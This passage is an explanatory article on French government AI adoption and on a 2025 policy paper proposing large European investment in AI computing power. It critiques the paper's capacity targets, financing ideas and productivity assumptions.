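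Claimants also find it much harder to appeal against a machine's mistake if they do not know that a machine was involved. Soizic Pénicaud cofounded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, which monitors government algorithms. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Soizic Pénicaud* (2026), she told deputies that administrations publish very little about the algorithms they use. The foresight delegation had made openness about algorithms a priority two years earlier. According to the Sénat's summary of its work, the delegation holds that trust begins with knowledge, and accepts AI in public services only if staff, users and citizens fully trust it.

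Doan's tolerance for error is reasonable where a named official checks the result and a mistake is easy to correct. Several of the gains that Cunéo and colleagues report meet these conditions. The legal department of the economic and financial ministries has halved the time it spends on document research. AI that searches documents also helps staff answer users of the *Services publics +* programme in three days on average, down from nineteen. These gains are not evidence that a model could decide cases by itself.

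### Slow ministries and fast civil servants

Doan predicted "enormous inertia", because big organisations are always slow and public ones especially so. The official programmes have been slow. In 2024 the government announced that a conversational tool called Albert would become standard for all public staff, but this never happened. By spring 2026 it was testing another assistant with 10,000 people in eight ministries, in a country with more than five million public officials. One ministry reported testing 74 AI tools, while another reported none. From 2023 to 2025 the state's digital directorate, the ministries and the employment agency France Travail together committed less than €54 million to AI.

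In an online survey published in April by modernisation.gouv.fr (2026), the government's website on reforming the state, 89% of 1,867 public employees said they used AI at work. About 55% used tools outside the official framework, and only 31% had received training from their employer. People who use AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so 89% is probably too high for the public service as a whole. Cunéo and colleagues say that unregulated use could reach 40% of public officials, but they take that figure from a study of local authority staff.

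So Doan was right about the institutions but seems to have been wrong about many of the people in them. Large size doesn't explain the delay very well either. Among French local authorities, 90% of the metropolitan areas and 85% of the regions have started AI projects, whereas 73% of communes with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have not tried AI and had no plans to in 2026. Big organisations at least have money and specialists. The inspectors blame old computer systems, tight operating budgets, sensitive data and the difficulty of moving staff or closing a service. In *Le service public à l’épreuve de l’intelligence artificielle*, Agnoux, Theuret and colleagues (2025) dispute that the public sector is behind business, and say only that it can't deploy AI in the same way.

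The unofficial use makes the accountability problem worse. If an official pastes a claimant's file into a public chatbot and copies out the answer, the ministry can't audit a step it doesn't know about, and the claimant can't contest it. The inspectors' first proposal is to give every public official a secure general-purpose AI. This is close to Doan's own condition for higher productivity, that the tools must be everywhere and therefore cheap.

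### The 2025 plan for European computing power

AI tools for everyone need a great deal of computing power. Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) argue in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* that much more of it should be in Europe. Antoine Levy is an economist at Berkeley, and Victor Storchan formerly led research at Mozilla AI. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques published their paper as an international AI summit opened in Paris.

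They begin with Europe's existing economic weakness. Since 2000, real disposable income per head has grown twice as fast in the United States as in the EU, and they attribute some 70% of the gap in GDP per head to lower productivity. Europe has only 4 to 5% of the world's computing power for AI, and its industrial electricity costs up to three times as much as America's. Hospitals, energy companies and armed forces that had come to depend on AI could no longer function properly if war, sanctions or a supplier's change of strategy cut off Europe's access to American computing power.

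They forecast that by 2030 AI will augment or automate most cognitive, industrial and administrative tasks, and that access to computing power will matter as much as access to coal did in the nineteenth century. The forecast is safer than it sounds, because "augment" would cover even an accountant asking a chatbot to check a formula. The dependence they fear would require something closer to automation, and they give no separate figure for that.

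DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just produced a strong model with unusually little computing power, which made huge investments look unnecessary. Doan and colleagues answer that the cost of training the most advanced models still rises by a factor of about 2.4 each year, even though the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after, but leading companies use the savings to attempt more. Newer models also do better when they compute for longer before answering.

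This is a good answer for anyone who wants Europe to build the best models, but it is less persuasive for many of the public services in Doan's first argument. A tax office could probably summarise letters with a two-year-old model at a small fraction of the original cost.

The authors set their targets in gigawatts (GW), a measure of the electrical power that data centres need:

| | Target | Reasoning | Estimated cost |
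|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5–6 GW by 2028 | 10% of US capacity, in line with relative GDP | €200–250 billion in the summary, €250–300 billion in the main text |
| Europe | 20 GW by 2030 | 16% of world AI capacity, in line with share of the world economy | €500–700 billion |

The cost for France is based on their estimate that installing a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips costs €40–50 billion. It is at least roughly double the €109 billion that President Macron had just announced.

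The European target of 20 GW does not follow from their other figures. They expect AI to use about 40 GW worldwide in 2030, and 16% of that is 6.4 GW. Reaching 20 GW requires taking 16% of the 130 GW they forecast for all data centres. They also project 56 GW of AI capacity for the United States alone in 2028, more than their figure for the whole world two years later, so they seem to have combined forecasts that disagree. A second method, matching the American share of data-centre power that goes to AI, gives them 17 GW. The cost is also a problem. At €40–50 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost at least €800 billion, unless much of it used older chips. They invite readers to dispute the calculation, and these problems are reasons to treat the totals as orders of magnitude.

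The French deadline looks unrealistic as well. By their own account, it takes at least five years to set up a data centre in France, so one started in early 2025 would not be ready until 2030, two years too late. They want Parliament to pass a bill that would speed up procedures for large data centres by letting them qualify as projects of major national interest, and they want the grid operator to give these centres priority. Even so, 5 to 6 GW is nearly a tenth of the combined capacity of France's nuclear reactors.

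They make four main proposals for raising the money:

- The EU would borrow collectively. Under NextGenerationEU, the recovery plan of 2020, the Commission sells bonds that the EU budget guarantees and passes the money to member states. Doan and colleagues would redirect what nobody has used and issue new bonds for computing clusters and power generation. Payments from the recovery plan's main fund end in December 2026, which leaves the new bonds, and borrowing on that scale would need every government's agreement.
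- Regulators would reduce the capital that insurers and banks must hold against AI investments. Under the EU's standard rules an insurer that buys unlisted shares generally needs capital worth about half their value, but less for infrastructure that qualifies as relatively safe. A lower requirement for AI would make it cheaper to invest life insurance and retirement savings there.
- Savers could put unlimited sums into dedicated AI funds and receive tax relief. The model is the *plan d'épargne en actions*, a French share account whose gains are free of income tax after five years, but which limits deposits.
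- Member states would align their research and innovation tax credits, so that a company building clusters in several countries had the same treatment in each. Companies might also write off spending on data more quickly, which would reduce their tax bills in the early years.

The second and third of these would expose ordinary savers to more risk. Insurers hold capital to cover losses when investments fail, and AI chips lose their value within a few years, unlike a port or a toll road. A fund that bought chips at a high price could lose money even if AI transformed the economy as the authors expect. They acknowledge that the costs are "staggering" and would mean giving up other projects, and they call the plan a gamble that Europe must take.

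### Adoption, ownership and the size of the gains

The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) argued in 2025 that adopting AI should take priority over sovereignty in the upstream parts of the industry, such as chips and data centres. The inspectorates' findings support this order. Companies told the inspectors that they had to reorganise their work before they saw returns from AI, which typically took one to four years. An annex to the French edition, *Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (2026), identifies organisation and management as the public sector's main difficulty, more than technology or law. New data centres would not address that difficulty, and if a country buys chips before its offices are ready to use them, the chips will be out of date by the time the offices are ready.

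Doan and colleagues could answer that a country that adopts AI on American servers becomes more dependent every year and finds it harder to leave. Some recent history supports this argument. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule limiting chip exports to several EU members, though not to France, and a new administration withdrew it in May.

But data centres on French soil would solve only part of this problem, because the plan assumes Nvidia chips. The US government could still stop new deliveries. It could not easily take back chips already installed, so a domestic stock would give Europe a few years' protection, which may be worth paying for in defence or health. This supports building a reserve of computing power for essential services, which could be far smaller than one proportionate to Europe's share of the world economy.

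The economist Daron Acemoğlu casts doubt on the "massive gains" in productivity that the plan takes for granted. Cunéo and colleagues cite his estimate that AI could add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, or less than 1% in total. They also cite research for France's AI commission that gives estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68, or about 7% over ten years. In an economy of roughly €3 trillion, Acemoğlu's estimate would be worth about €20 billion a year by the end of the decade, and the median about €200 billion.

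If Acemoğlu is right, a French programme of €200 billion or more would be very hard to justify on economic grounds. At the median estimate, it might pay for itself, provided that the gains depend on having the computers in France. Acemoğlu assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate fewer than 5% of tasks within ten years, which now looks too low because models have improved so much since 2024. But better models strengthen the case for using AI more than the case for owning the data centres.

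Acemoğlu's second objection is about power. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argued that new technology often enriches the people who control it long before it benefits anyone else. He discussed who controls AI again in an essay published on the same day as the policy paper. Doan and his colleagues worry that a dependent Europe could not shape its own future. They say much less about who within Europe would shape it, and they invite "private French and European fortunes" to help pay. Moving ownership from California to Paris would give French workers no more say over how their employers use AI.

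European investment has grown since, mostly as promises. The day after the paper appeared, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. The plan includes €20 billion for a few very large computing sites. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion funding round for the French developer Mistral AI. Even if all the InvestAI money arrives, it will be less than half of what Doan and colleagues asked for. The inspectors cite a broad estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies worldwide spent $1.8 trillion on AI in 2025.

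### Public role and views on risk

*Causeur* still introduced Doan as a senior civil servant when it published his essay on AI and creation in August 2026. He contributes to the AI debate mainly as an essayist and guest speaker, including in an episode of the current-affairs podcast *Le Nouvel Esprit public*. He stresses the risks of unreliable answers, cost and dependence on American computing power. He does not discuss AI safety or losing control of AI systems in the 2025 interview or the policy paper, and does not appear to have taken a public position on either issue.
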